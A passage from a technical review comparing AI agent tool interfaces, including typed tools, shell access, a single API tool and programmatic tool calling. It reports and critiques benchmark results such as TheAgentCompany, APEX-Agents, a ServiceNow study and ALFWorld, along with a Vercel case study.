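| Shell only | 69.4% (63.7–74.9) | 264,000, $0.37 | 67.1% (61.4–72.7) | 377,000, $0.56 |
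| Shell and typed tools | 67.2% (61.3–73.0) | 569,000, $0.55 | 66.3% (60.3–72.2) | 508,000, $0.60 |
| Shell with saved tools | 67.1% (61.2–72.7) | 249,000, $0.35 | 66.4% (61.0–71.8) | 436,000, $0.61 |
| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9% (46.8–59.1) | 406,000, $0.64 | 45.1% (39.2–51.2) | 242,000, $0.54 |

On APEX-Agents, the score is the average share of grading criteria that the agent's work meets:

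| Interface | Opus 4.8 score (95% interval) | Opus 4.8 tokens, cost | GPT-5.5 score (95% interval) | GPT-5.5 tokens, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools only | 41.1% (37.4–44.8) | 397,000, $0.73 | 39.8% (36.1–43.4) | 328,000, $0.52 |
| Shell only | 48.5% (44.9–52.2) | 215,000, $0.48 | 44.6% (40.8–48.3) | 176,000, $0.40 |
| Shell and typed tools | 47.2% (43.5–50.8) | 396,000, $0.60 | 45.5% (41.8–49.3) | 257,000, $0.42 |
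| Shell with saved tools | 46.9% (43.3–50.7) | 237,000, $0.50 | 45.9% (42.2–49.7) | 228,000, $0.44 |
| Programmatic tool calling | 40.1% (36.5–43.7) | 337,000, $0.61 | 37.8% (34.2–41.5) | 256,000, $0.48 |

Opus 4.8 completed 50.6 percent of TheAgentCompany tasks in full with only a shell, compared with 24.1 percent with only typed tools. On APEX-Agents, the shares were 30.0 percent with the shell and 24.2 percent with typed tools. GPT-5.5 improved by similar amounts with the shell.

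Every interface got the same tasks, so the researchers could also compare scores task by task, which removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others. Averaged over both models, the shell scored 24.6 points higher than typed tools on TheAgentCompany (95 percent interval 20.6 to 29.0) and 6.2 points higher on APEX-Agents (3.6 to 8.7). Similarly, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that simple agents with a terminal matched or outperformed agents with MCP tools.

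The shell's lead over typed tools is much less consistent on APEX-Agents than on TheAgentCompany. On APEX-Agents, the shell did better in 220 of 960 pairings of a task with a model and worse in 144. On TheAgentCompany, it did better in 161 of 348 pairings and worse in 15. Many of the 144 losses on APEX-Agents are probably due to chance rather than to typed tools suiting the task, because the shell alone and the shell with saved tools each beat the other about 160 times despite having almost the same average score.

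### Adding typed tools to the shell

Agents with both a shell and typed tools did not beat agents with only a shell, as they should have if typed tools made some jobs easier or more reliable. Adding typed tools changed the score by −0.6 points on TheAgentCompany (−3.0 to +1.9) and −0.2 points on APEX-Agents (−2.4 to +1.9), so a gain of more than about 2 points is unlikely on either.

The agents moved much of their work to the typed tools when these were available, and the results were about the same. With only a shell, they made a median of 11 to 14 shell calls per task on TheAgentCompany, depending on the model. With typed tools as well, the median fell to 6 in the tasks where they used the shell at all. On APEX-Agents, it fell from 7 or 8 to 3.

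Judging by this comparison, the 60 extra definitions are unlikely to have lowered scores on TheAgentCompany by more than 3 points. The agents with only typed tools did so badly because they lacked something the shell provides. Confusion over the list cannot explain their low scores, since agents with the same 60 tools and a shell scored 24.1 points higher.

Adding the typed tools to the shell raised token use in all four combinations of model and benchmark, by 35 to 116 percent. Most of the increase on TheAgentCompany probably comes from resending the tool definitions on every turn. The calls and their results took up only 2,300 more tokens at the median. Even if the model reread those tokens on each of 13 turns, they would account for about 30,000 tokens, while the actual increase was 131,000 for GPT-5.5 and 305,000 for Opus 4.8. Caching reduced the effect on price, as it usually does with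 repeated definitions. Opus 4.8's token use more than doubled, but its cost rose by about half.

### What the agents used the shell for

The researchers counted 94.3 percent of shell calls on TheAgentCompany and 96.5 percent on APEX-Agents as combining several operations. Their definition includes even `cd project && ls`, which only enters a folder and lists its contents, so these figures overstate how much real composition took place, and the kinds of commands used are more informative.

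On TheAgentCompany, a typical call had four commands on two lines. Text utilities and programs that send web requests, such as `curl`, were common. The agents often called the APIs of the company's services and filtered the results, much as the ticket-closing script does. On APEX-Agents, a typical call was 12 lines long and contained a small program, usually in Python, that worked on the files. The shell therefore served largely as a general API tool on TheAgentCompany and largely as a Python interpreter on APEX-Agents. A developer could offer either of these without a full shell.

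Agents made fewer calls with the shell than with typed tools. The median number of calls fell from 13.0 to 7.5 on APEX-Agents, but only from 14.0 to 12.8 on TheAgentCompany. The calls also put less text into the context. Their names, arguments and results took up 10,400 tokens per task instead of 15,600 on APEX-Agents, and 9,000 instead of 19,600 on TheAgentCompany.

The agents with only typed tools also repeated themselves more. On TheAgentCompany, 16.2 percent of their calls exactly repeated an earlier call in the same task, with the same tool and arguments, compared with 0.3 percent for the shell. Mak and colleagues suggest that a shell can bundle repeated operations into one call, but checking for replies is a more likely source of the repeats. A loop over 40 tickets uses a different ticket number each time, so it would not count as exact repetition even with typed tools. An agent waiting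 for a coworker, however, might call `rocketchat_get_direct_history` several times with the same arguments, whereas a shell command can wait and check again by itself. This would also explain why only 1.7 percent of typed-tool calls were exact repeats on APEX-Agents, where tasks don't involve waiting for coworkers. The shell figure also misses some repetition, because two commands can do the same thing without matching exactly.

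### Scripts that agents wrote and kept

A shell lets an agent make its own specialised tools. Across the two benchmarks, Opus 4.8 saved 53 scripts and GPT-5.5 saved 22, and the agents reran a little over half of these 75 in later tasks. The most used script on TheAgentCompany, `owncloud_dav.py`, appeared in 122 of the 348 task-model pairs.

The agents had largely rebuilt the typed catalogue. Ten of the 15 most-used scripts on TheAgentCompany did similar jobs to tools Mak and colleagues had already written. Seven of them were for Rocket.Chat, with names such as `rocketchat_cli.py`, `rocketchat_dm.py` and `rocketchat.py`. The list combines both models' scripts, so neither model necessarily had all seven. Agent-written libraries can evidently fill up with near-duplicates too.

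Saving scripts did not improve the scores. Compared with a plain shell, the score changed by −1.6 points on TheAgentCompany (−3.6 to +0.3) and −0.2 points on APEX-Agents (−2.4 to +2.0). Token use rose in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and fell by 6 percent in the fourth, Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany.

The saved scripts were also no more reliable than new commands. Opus 4.8's scripts worked about as often as its new code. GPT-5.5's worked less often, mostly because it passed arguments that its own scripts rejected. On APEX-Agents, 80.1 percent of its calls to saved scripts succeeded, compared with 86.2 percent for new code. A model that can write a working request in a few lines has little to gain from saving it and having to remember how to call it. Saved tools might be useful where the code is longer or harder to get right.

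### A catalogue that could not run programs

Of the 60 typed tools, six work on local files, the other 54 work on the four services, and none can run a program. But Xu and colleagues designed TheAgentCompany for agents with a browser and a terminal, and write that agents need to run programs in most of the tasks. One task, for example, is to copy the code of the JanusGraph database to the agent's machine, build it and start it as a server. An agent with the typed tools can read the code on GitLab but can't build the database or start it. Its score on this task therefore reflects what the catalogue leaves out rather than how well the model chooses or calls tools.

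The problem also occurs outside software engineering. In a project management task, the agent has to move unfinished work to the next sprint, notify the people responsible, run a script that measures how much of the code the tests cover, and write a report. An agent with only typed tools can do the first two steps but can't run the script, so it earns some credit without completing the task.

The shell had its largest lead in software engineering, which accounts for 69 of the benchmark's 175 tasks. But with two models, those tasks make up at most 138 of the 348 pairings, so at least 23 of the shell's 161 wins came from other kinds of work. The shell did at least as well as typed tools in every job category. Some tasks outside software engineering also require running a program, so the size of the shell's lead on tasks that both kinds of agent could have finished is still unknown. A cleaner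 comparison would use only tasks that a person could complete with the 60 tools.

The results for programmatic tool calling also suggest that running other programs was important. Programmatic tool calling let the model write loops and process results in code, but only with the same 60 tools. It raised the average score on TheAgentCompany by 3.5 points (0.8 to 6.2) over calling the tools directly, and the whole gain came from Opus 4.8. The shell scored another 21.2 points higher. If the shell's main advantage were the ability to combine operations, programmatic tool calling should have closed much more of that gap. However, it may have done worse than it could have, because the models seem to have had trouble writing these programs. Only 65.2 percent of its calls succeeded, compared with 93.3 percent of direct calls.

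On APEX-Agents, the typed catalogue also lacks a tool for running code, which the benchmark's designers expected agents to have. The original benchmark includes this tool, with instructions to use it for calculations. It was the most-used tool in tests by Vidgen and colleagues, with about 256,000 calls over 30,720 runs. Mak and colleagues turned it into their shell, so the agents with only typed tools did not have it.

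The shell may have led on these tasks because its programs could open the files directly, instead of going through the typed tools for every read. The ability to do arithmetic probably doesn't explain the whole lead, since programs written for programmatic tool calling can do arithmetic too, yet that interface scored 1.5 points lower than direct calls (−3.9 to +0.9). The shell's lead was smallest in corporate law, where all five interfaces scored about the same. On this benchmark, agents typically failed because they left out a requirement, misapplied a professional rule or reported a wrong number, and a shell does little to prevent the first two.

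A different catalogue might have performed better. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 1,668 typed tools for the same four services, compared with the 54 that Mak and colleagues wrote. The larger catalogue includes a tool for merging a finished change into a project's code, while the smaller one can only propose a change. On the other hand, Mak and colleagues wrote their tools with the tasks in mind, so their agents didn't have to search through hundreds of irrelevant ones. A company that connects ready-made MCP servers wouldn't have that advantage.

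Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found that typed tools can also outperform a different general tool, a text-based web browser. When the researchers supplied the right typed tools for each task, agents using them scored 13.79 points higher and cost 54 percent less than agents that reached the services through the browser. The agents with typed tools could also run Python, so they didn't face the gap that held back the typed-only agents in the study by Mak and colleagues.

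If Mak and colleagues failed to block a shortcut to the answers, it would also have inflated the scores of agents with a shell. The typed-only agents had more tools but could do less, so the experiment can't show that having more tools makes agents do worse. It does show that a small typed catalogue can severely limit agents when the work includes running programs, and that adding typed tools to a shell gave two models from 2026 no measurable benefit.

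### Vercel's data agent

The best-known case of a company replacing typed tools with a shell is based on five test queries. Qu's December 2025 post *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools* describes d0, an agent that the web-hosting company Vercel built for its staff. Employees ask it questions in ordinary language, and it answers by writing database queries in SQL.

The old version had 17 tools, among them `SearchSchema`, `JoinPathFinder` and `SyntaxValidator`. The new one has two. `ExecuteCommand` is a shell, which the model uses to read files that describe the company's data. `ExecuteSQL` runs the finished query, and the old version had it too. Vercel compared the versions on the five queries:

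| | 17 tools | Shell and `ExecuteSQL` |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |
| Average steps | about 12 | about 7 |

The success rate rose from 80 to 100 percent, a difference of one query out of five. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025), a summary of the post, wrongly calls this improvement statistically significant. If the two versions were equally reliable and one of the ten runs failed, there would be a 50 percent chance that the failure came from the old version.

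The savings in time and tokens are more convincing, though one query accounts for some of them. The old version took 724 seconds on the query it failed, compared with 141 for the new version. Without that query, the new version is still about 2.6 times as fast, instead of 3.5, and uses about 35 percent fewer tokens. The old version's reported average of 12 steps can't be right for all five queries, because the failed query alone took 100 steps, which makes the average at least 20. Perhaps the reported average leaves that query out.

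Besides cutting the number of tools, Vercel also removed long instructions, hand-written code that chose which information the model would see, and checks on the model's work. Many of the old tools, such as `GenerateAnalysisPlan` and `ClarifyIntent`, covered parts of the model's own reasoning and did not act on any outside service, so removing them is different from removing a tool like `close_ticket`. ZenML suggests that a newer model might explain part of the improvement, but the code Qu gives for the old version specifies the same model as the new one, Claude Opus 4.5.

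The new design also depends on Vercel's circumstances. Vercel gives the agent read-only access to its data warehouse, so a bad query can return a wrong answer but can't change the records. Qu credits much of the success to the consistently named, clearly written files that describe the data, and warns that with poor documentation the agent would only produce wrong queries faster. Even for Vercel, a shell doesn't replace SQL. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* describes a later test with the software company Braintrust, in which SQL was still the most direct way to answer questions about structured data.

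## What explains the difference: number, coverage, granularity or format?

Replacing a catalogue of typed tools with a shell changes at least four things. The model has fewer tools (number), it can usually do more with them (coverage), each tool handles a wider range of jobs (granularity), and the model writes a command instead of a structured call (format). Mak and colleagues changed all four together, so we can't tell from their result which one mattered.

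### Three agents on three platforms

Researchers at ServiceNow, whose software companies use to run their IT departments, did more to separate these explanations. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, they tested agents on 729 tasks: 330 on ServiceNow's own platform, 192 on GitLab and 207 on ERPNext, an open-source program for managing accounts, stock and staff. A typical task is to order an iPad from the company's catalogue or create a sales invoice, and most tasks need only a few API requests. The researchers adapted the ServiceNow and GitLab tasks from benchmarks for browser agents, so the choice of tasks did not favour agents that work through an API.

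They compared three agents, all running on the same scaffold:

- The typed-tool agent used an open-source MCP server for each platform, with 83 tools for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab and 7 for ERPNext. The researchers did not extend the servers.
- The browser agent clicked, typed and read pages through 21 browser tools.
- The terminal agent had a shell and a file system, and sent requests to the platform's API.

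These are the success rates with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Agent | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext | All tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 11.5% | 45.2% | 55.6% | 32.9% | $0.51 |
| Browser | 72.4% | 82.9% | 61.8% | 72.2% | $3.29 |
| Terminal | 73.6% | 76.5% | 67.6% | 72.7% | $0.56 |

The terminal agent also led the typed-tool agent by 35 to 40 points with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The browser agent was about as accurate as the terminal agent with every model except Gemini, but it cost two to eight times as much.

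### Missing operations and missing fields

The ServiceNow catalogue is long but has large gaps. It has 15 tools for planning software development and 12 for editing automated workflows, but none for ordering an item, and 90 of the tasks ask the agent to order something. Typed-tool agents completed none of these, whichever model they used, while terminal agents completed 96 percent. The catalogue also has no tool for reading a dashboard chart, acting as another user, or handling hardware and problem records. By the researchers' count, 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks were impossible with the supplied tools. (The count isn't exact, because the Sonnet 4.6 agent still completed about nine of them, apparently by indirect routes.)

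The gaps on the other platforms were smaller. The ERPNext server can create, read and update records but not delete them, which rules out ten tasks. The GitLab server has tools for milestones but hides them unless the user changes a setting.

The researchers then compared the agents on the 444 tasks of types that all three could attempt, again with Sonnet 4.6:

| Agent | ServiceNow (120) | GitLab (127) | ERPNext (197) | All 444 |
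|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 24.2% | 66.9% | 58.4% | 51.6% |
| Browser | 66.7% | 86.4% | 60.7% | 69.6% |
| Terminal | 75.8% | 80.2% | 66.0% | 72.7% |

The terminal agent completed about 290 more tasks than the typed-tool agent on the full benchmark, but only about 94 more on these 444 tasks. Missing operations therefore account for roughly two thirds of the gap.

Missing coverage probably explains much of the remaining third too, but at the level of single fields. A tool such as `create_incident` may let the agent set only a few of the dozens of fields that the platform's API accepts. If a task requires any other field, the agent can't create the incident correctly. Fifty ServiceNow tasks require a new record, and the catalogue has a tool for creating the right kind of record for 30 of them. Typed-tool agents completed an average of 2 percent of the 50, or one task, compared with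 89 percent for terminal agents. Many tasks that counted as possible were therefore nearly impossible in practice for typed-tool agents.

The terminal agent had gaps too, failing all ten tasks that involved acting as another user, while browser agents completed 95 percent of them. The API accepted the terminal agent's request, but switching users depends on cookies in a browser session, and none of the agents worked out how to capture and resend them.

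Wider coverage also helps only if the model chooses the right interface for each task. On ServiceNow with Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent completed 55 tasks that the browser agent failed, and failed 51 that the browser agent completed. An agent that always picked the better interface would have scored 89 percent. With both interfaces, Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1 percent, no better than with either alone. It used the browser for 82 percent of its calls, sometimes making 30 to 50 calls to filter a list that a few API requests could have filtered. Opus 4.6 did benefit, scoring 83.0 percent with both and 79.1 percent with only the terminal.

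### One API tool and no shell

The researchers built a fourth agent to find out how much the terminal itself contributed. Its only tool was `api_call`, which is much like the `api_request` tool in the helpdesk example. The agent had no shell, no files and no way to run a program.

| Agent | Sonnet 4.6 | Cost per task | Opus 4.6 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 32.9% | $0.51 | 39.2% | $0.58 |
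| `api_call` | 73.5% | $0.15 | 79.2% | $0.25 |
| Terminal | 72.7% | $0.56 | 78.7% | $1.22 |

The `api_call` agent and the terminal agent could both send any request that their account permitted, but only the terminal agent had a shell. Their scores differ by less than a point, well within the margin of error, so the shell added no measurable accuracy on these tasks. The `api_call` agent and the typed-tool agent both made structured tool calls without a shell, but their scores differ by 40 points. Most of the terminal agent's advantage therefore came from being able to send any request, which a developer can offer without a terminal. The result also makes it unlikely that structured tool calls held the typed-tool agent back.

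The terminal agent's behaviour supports the same conclusion. On ServiceNow with Sonnet 4.6, 97.3 percent of its calls were `curl` commands to the platform's API. It used the shell as a more awkward version of `api_call`, and it often had trouble with quotation marks when it put structured data inside a command. Retries after these problems may explain part of the extra cost.

The shell had little chance to be useful in these tasks, though. Few required the same operation on dozens of records, where a loop saves many calls. They also did not produce results too large for the context, which a shell can save to a file and filter. In Mak and colleagues' software company, where many tasks involve running programs, an agent with only `api_call` would have faced the same limit as their typed-tool agents.

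The researchers conclude that granularity explains most of the gap between typed tools and the terminal. But replacing 83 narrow tools with `api_call` also changes coverage, because `api_call` can set every field and reach every operation in the API. A fair test of granularity would compare `api_call` with a set of narrow tools that can do everything it can.

### Does the length of the list explain the gap?

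The ServiceNow and GitLab tool catalogues are almost the same length, yet Sonnet 4.6 scored 11.5 percent with one and 45.2 percent with the other. The terminal agent scored about the same on both platforms, so harder tasks can't explain the gap. On the tasks that all three agents could attempt, the scores were still far apart, at 24.2 and 66.9 percent. On those tasks, GPT-5.4 with 81 GitLab tools scored within 4 points of GPT-5.4 with a terminal, so a list of about 80 tools does not by itself prevent good results.

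On ERPNext, the typed-tool agents had only seven tools and came within 8 points of the terminal agents on the shared tasks, whichever model they used. The short list may not be the reason, because most of the seven tools are also fairly general. `create_document` creates any kind of record, and `get_doctype_fields` returns the fields that record has. The ERPNext tools therefore differ from ServiceNow's in number, granularity and coverage all at once, as does `api_call`.

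An experimenter could isolate the effect of the number of tools by giving the `api_call` agent the 83 typed tools as well and checking whether its score fell. The ServiceNow study does not include this test, but Mak and colleagues ran a close equivalent when they added 60 typed tools to a shell, and the scores barely changed.

The researchers also rule out token overhead as a cause, on the grounds that the typed-tool agents were the cheapest. They cost less than the terminal agents in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and platform, but an agent that has no tool for a job may stop early. With Sonnet 4.6, the typed-tool agent made 4.6 calls per task and the terminal agent made 10.8. On the 444 shared tasks, the typed-tool agent was more expensive with three of the four models. Dividing Sonnet 4.6's cost by its success rate on the full benchmark gives a cost per completed task of $1.55 with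 typed tools, $0.77 with the terminal and $0.20 with `api_call`.

The overhead does show up in the cost per call. The typed-tool agent with Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 18 cents per call on ServiceNow and 12 on GitLab, but only 2.5 on ERPNext, where it had seven tools. The terminal agent averaged between 3 and 7 cents on all three. Long lists of tool definitions probably account for some of the difference, and large tool results for some of the rest. In ten searches of a ServiceNow knowledge base, typed-tool agents used an average of 391,000 tokens and terminal agents 14,000, with the same success rate.

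A long tool list made each step more expensive, but there is little sign that it caused many of the failures. An agent with no tool for ordering a laptop, for example, will fail at that task even if its list is short.

### The same functions as ten tools, four, two or one

Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, varied granularity while keeping the underlying functions the same. They wrote 81 tasks for simulated settings such as farms, warehouses and homes, and offered the functions for each setting in four ways. For the smart home, the most detailed version has eight tools, such as `set_device` and `read_sensor`. Another has four, such as `set_room_mode` and `manage_automation`. A third has only `smart_home_query` and `smart_home_control`, and the last puts everything into a single `smart_home` tool, with an argument that names the action. Nine small models,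 with 0.3 to 21 billion parameters, tried every version:

| Tools | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

With one tool, the model has to make the choice between tools inside the arguments instead, using a longer and more complicated schema. In more than a quarter of single-tool runs, the models never called the tool. Some reported that they had finished the job, and others wrote the names of tools that didn't exist.

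Four tools worked best for eight of the nine models, but the four-tool version also requires fewer calls. For example, securing the house for the night takes eight calls with the most detailed tools, three with the four-tool version, and five with two tools or one. Some of the improvement probably comes from having fewer calls to get right. Argument scores also use a different answer key for each version, so the doubling from 20 to 40 percent partly reflects an easier target.

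Paschalides and colleagues emphasize that a model with 3.2 billion parameters and well-chosen tools beat one with 20.9 billion parameters and badly chosen tools. This result is weak evidence about granularity, because the smaller model also won when both had four tools, by 61 percent to 44 percent.

In this experiment a single tool did worst, whereas `api_call` did as well as anything in the ServiceNow study. One likely reason is that the ServiceNow study used Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which are far more capable than any of the nine models here. Another is familiarity, since a model may have seen thousands of requests to GitLab's API during training, but the actions that `smart_home` accepts were new to all nine. Merging tools seems safe when the model already knows what to write in the arguments, and risky when it has to work that out from one large schema.

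### What the model has to know

Without typed definitions, the model has to remember the API's field names, look them up or find them by trial and error.

Giving terminal agents the platforms' documentation barely changed their overall scores. In the ServiceNow researchers' tests, Sonnet 4.6 went from 72.7 to 71.8 percent and Opus 4.6 from 78.7 to 79.2. The effect varied by platform, however. Sonnet 4.6 lost 6 points on ServiceNow, whose 61,000 pages mostly explain the web interface, and spent many of its calls there on reading. It gained almost 5 points on ERPNext, where each page describes one kind of record and its fields. ERPNext is also the least widely used of the three platforms, so the model probably had more to learn about it.

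Notes that the agents wrote for themselves were more useful. In another experiment, the terminal agent with Sonnet 4.6 could save files, which the researchers call skills, and read them in later tasks:

| Platform | Success without skills | Success with skills | Cost without skills | Cost with skills | Files saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 73.6% | 77.0% | $0.78 | $0.44 | 11 |
| GitLab | 76.5% | 78.1% | $0.28 | $0.31 | 2 |
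| ERPNext | 67.6% | 72.9% | $0.46 | $0.35 | 25 |

The agent went through each platform's tasks only once, in a fixed order, so gains of 2 to 5 points could partly be luck. The 44 percent saving on ServiceNow is more convincing.

The saved scripts in Mak and colleagues' study brought no such benefit, perhaps because they held mostly code that was easy to write again. The agents in the ServiceNow study mostly saved facts they had learned from mistakes. A typical skill gives a single API call as its procedure, along with notes that mostly list pitfalls, permitted values, and the API's names for fields that the web interface labels differently. According to one file, an ERPNext setting named `so_required` does the opposite of what its name suggests. A good tool definition would have included some of the information the agent saved. The agent found almost nothing worth saving on GitLab, whose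 API the model already knew well.

If general tools depend on knowledge and skill, weaker models should lose more with them, and they did. The researchers repeated the main comparison with two smaller open models:

| Model | Typed tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.4% | 25.0% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.9% | 34.8% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 68.9% | 77.5% |

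Moving from Gemini to Qwen lowered the terminal agent's score by 23 points but the typed-tool agent's by only 5. The terminal agent still scored much higher, because typed tools can't make up for operations missing from the catalogue. The researchers did not test `api_call` with these models. Small models handled the single tool badly in the smart-home experiment, so `api_call` may not work as well for them as it did for Claude.

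### Tool calls and commands with the same abilities

Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, isolated format with a method they call MICA. They started with one list of permitted actions and presented it to the model either as MCP tools or as commands. For example, an agent can walk to a desk by writing either of these lines:

```
{"name": "alfworld__go", "arguments": {"destination": "desk 1"}}
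bench alfworld go --destination 'desk 1'
```

The software converts both lines into the same action and carries it out the same way. The commands aren't a shell, because the agent can't join them, write a loop or run other programs. Models also wouldn't know the `bench` program from training, the way they know `git`. The experiment therefore leaves out two of the main reasons for using a shell and tests only how the model reads and writes the actions.

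Six models carried out 134 household tasks in a text-based game called ALFWorld, 100 shopping tasks in WebShop and 100 science experiments in ScienceWorld. These are their scores out of 100:

| Model | ALFWorld, commands | ALFWorld, MCP | WebShop, commands | WebShop, MCP | ScienceWorld, commands | ScienceWorld, MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 | 41.8 | 58.3 | 64.1 | 41.0 | 37.9 |
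| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 35.1 | 59.5 | 56.8 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 | 20.1 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 39.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 | 78.4 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 | 95.5 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 77.5 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.7 | 67.2 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 51.2 | 54.0 |

Format can make a large difference in a particular case. Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 on ALFWorld with commands and 20.1 with MCP, a difference of about 49 tasks. But on WebShop, the same model scored 4.9 points higher with MCP.

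But neither format is better overall. Commands won 10 of the 18 comparisons and MCP won 8. Excluding Qwen3-14B's collapse, MCP led by an average of half a point. Half of the differences are smaller than 4 points, which could easily be chance with about 100 tasks. The strongest models in each environment also tended to show small differences. Format alone could hardly explain the terminal's consistent lead of 35 to 40 points in the ServiceNow study.

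A rise in invalid calls doesn't explain Qwen3-14B's collapse, since 22.6 percent of its attempts on ALFWorld failed with each format. With MCP, it averaged 57 model requests per task instead of 47 but finished fewer tasks. The format seems to have changed which actions it chose, although Shi and colleagues don't explain why this model was affected so much more than the smaller and larger models in its family.

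The effect on errors was more direct on WebShop, where every model's rate of failed attempts was 1.1 to 8.9 percentage points lower with MCP. Quotation marks caused some of the failures. In one task, an agent used a command to search for "men's dress shirts", and the apostrophe ended the quoted text too early. The agent had to try again, its search took a different course, and it ran out of steps. With MCP, where an apostrophe needs no special treatment, the same model bought a suitable shirt.

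Shi and colleagues also report that 94.3 percent of 2,004 paired runs diverged at some point, usually early. They count a pair as diverging as soon as the two runs choose different actions, even if both succeed. They also didn't compare these pairs with pairs that used the same format twice, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the divergence the format caused.

They had more success with a method for repairing failed calls. After an error, the model states an action in a neutral form. Once the software has confirmed that the action is valid, the model rewrites the same action in the required format. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by 0.8 to 9.0 points in all three environments with both formats. A scaffold can therefore reduce the harm from a badly suited format without changing the tools, although the extra step also gives the model a second chance to pick a better action.

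Evidence from programming is similar. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, gave three models 65 real software bugs to fix, with ten attempts at each. One condition gave the agent only bash, and another added simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files, all of which bash can already do. Each model fixed about the same share of bugs either way. The extra tools raised token use for the two stronger models, because the agents made several calls to do work that one bash command could have done. They lowered token use for the weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, partly by preventing malformed commands and broken edits.

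Comparisons of finished products are harder to interpret because the scaffold can matter more than the format. In a GitHub experiment by Alier Forment and colleagues, there were 13 pairs of runs in which the same model and scaffold completed the task with both an MCP server and the command line. The MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command-line run, with a median ratio of 0.93, and most of the ratios were within the range of variation between identical runs. Changing the scaffold raised the median from about 15,000 tokens to 289,000. The three main agents in the ServiceNow study shared a scaffold, so the scaffold can't explain the gap between them.

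Agents also don't always use the interface that an experimenter gives them. In an earlier trial, Alier Forment and colleagues attached GitHub's MCP server but left other routes to the repository open. Only 6 of 21 runs relied entirely on the MCP tools, and another 6 finished the task through the shell without calling them. Telling agents which interface to use made little difference, so the researchers removed the credentials the other routes needed.

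## What changes when an agent calls its tools from code?

The agents that Shi and colleagues tested could not combine actions in either format. Programmatic tool calling, which some developers call code mode, removes that limit without adding a shell. The model writes a short program that calls typed tools, and the model reads only what the program prints.

### How it works

Anthropic's version goes through these steps:

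1. The developer marks the tools that code may call, and Anthropic's software turns each definition into a Python function.
2. The model writes a program that uses those functions.
3. The program starts in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code.
4. When the program reaches a tool call, it pauses. The scaffold runs the tool as usual, but the result goes to the program instead of the model.
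5. When the program ends, its printed output enters the model's context.

For the helpdesk task, the model might write this:

```python
tickets = await search_tickets(status="open", created_before="2026-09-06")
closed = 0
for t in tickets:
    await close_ticket(ticket_id=t["id"])
    await send_email(to=t["owner_email"],
                     body=f"We have closed ticket {t['id']}.")
    closed += 1
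print(f"Closed {closed} of {len(tickets)} tickets")
```

The program has the same loop as the earlier shell script, but it can act on the helpdesk only through the three tools. The model still needs to be told which functions exist, so their definitions normally stay in its context. Some systems leave these out too. *DADL* (2026) describes a code mode in which the model is given only two tools, one for finding functions and one for running programs. The savings in such a system come from both code and tool search.

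### Fifty tickets, one by one and in a loop

Suppose 50 tickets qualify. The instructions, definitions and task take up 2,000 tokens and the search results 10,000. Each closure or email adds 100 tokens, half for the call and half for its result. The program is 300 tokens long and prints at most 100.

| How the agent works | Model turns | Input tokens, all turns | Tokens the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
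| One call per turn | 102 | 1,719,000 | about 5,000 |
| All closures in one turn, all emails in the next | 4 | 53,000 | about 5,000 |
| One program | 2 | 4,400 | 300 |

The turns include a final reply to the user. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input costs as much as 192,000, 25,000 and 2,600 uncached tokens.

Most of the saving in turns comes from making many calls at once, which doesn't require code. A comparison with an agent that makes one call per turn therefore exaggerates what code adds. Code does keep the tickets and confirmations out of the context, and it means the model doesn't have to write out 100 calls. It saves less if the model has to read the tickets, for example to write each owner a personal explanation.

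### Does the agent complete more tasks?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, introduced CodeAct, in which each of an agent's actions is a piece of Python. They compared it with calls in plain text and in JSON, the usual structured format, by testing 17 models on 82 tasks that typically need several calls to several tools, such as planning a trip. Code had or tied for the highest success rate with 12 of the models. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4 percent of the tasks with code, 53.7 percent with plain text and 52.4 percent with JSON. On a separate test in which each request needed a single call, the same model did better with JSON (82.7 percent) than with code (76.7 percent), so its advantage with code came from combining calls.

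The test also put the other formats at a disadvantage. A JSON action could contain only one tool call, and each run stopped after ten turns. Current models can make dozens of calls in one turn.

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) contains 323 tasks for simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting service, each with 25 to 33 tools. A task succeeds only if the agent makes exactly the right changes to the database. In a second condition, the agent also had `exec_code`, which runs Python programs that can call the same tools. All 11 models improved, and the average success rate rose from 54.6 to 63.9 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 20 percentage points and GPT-5.5 gained 5.

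When the models called tools from code, the average number of tool calls per task fell from 60.4 to 15.9, not counting calls inside programs, but the number of turns fell only from 14.9 to 9.9. Without code, the models had already been making about four calls per turn.

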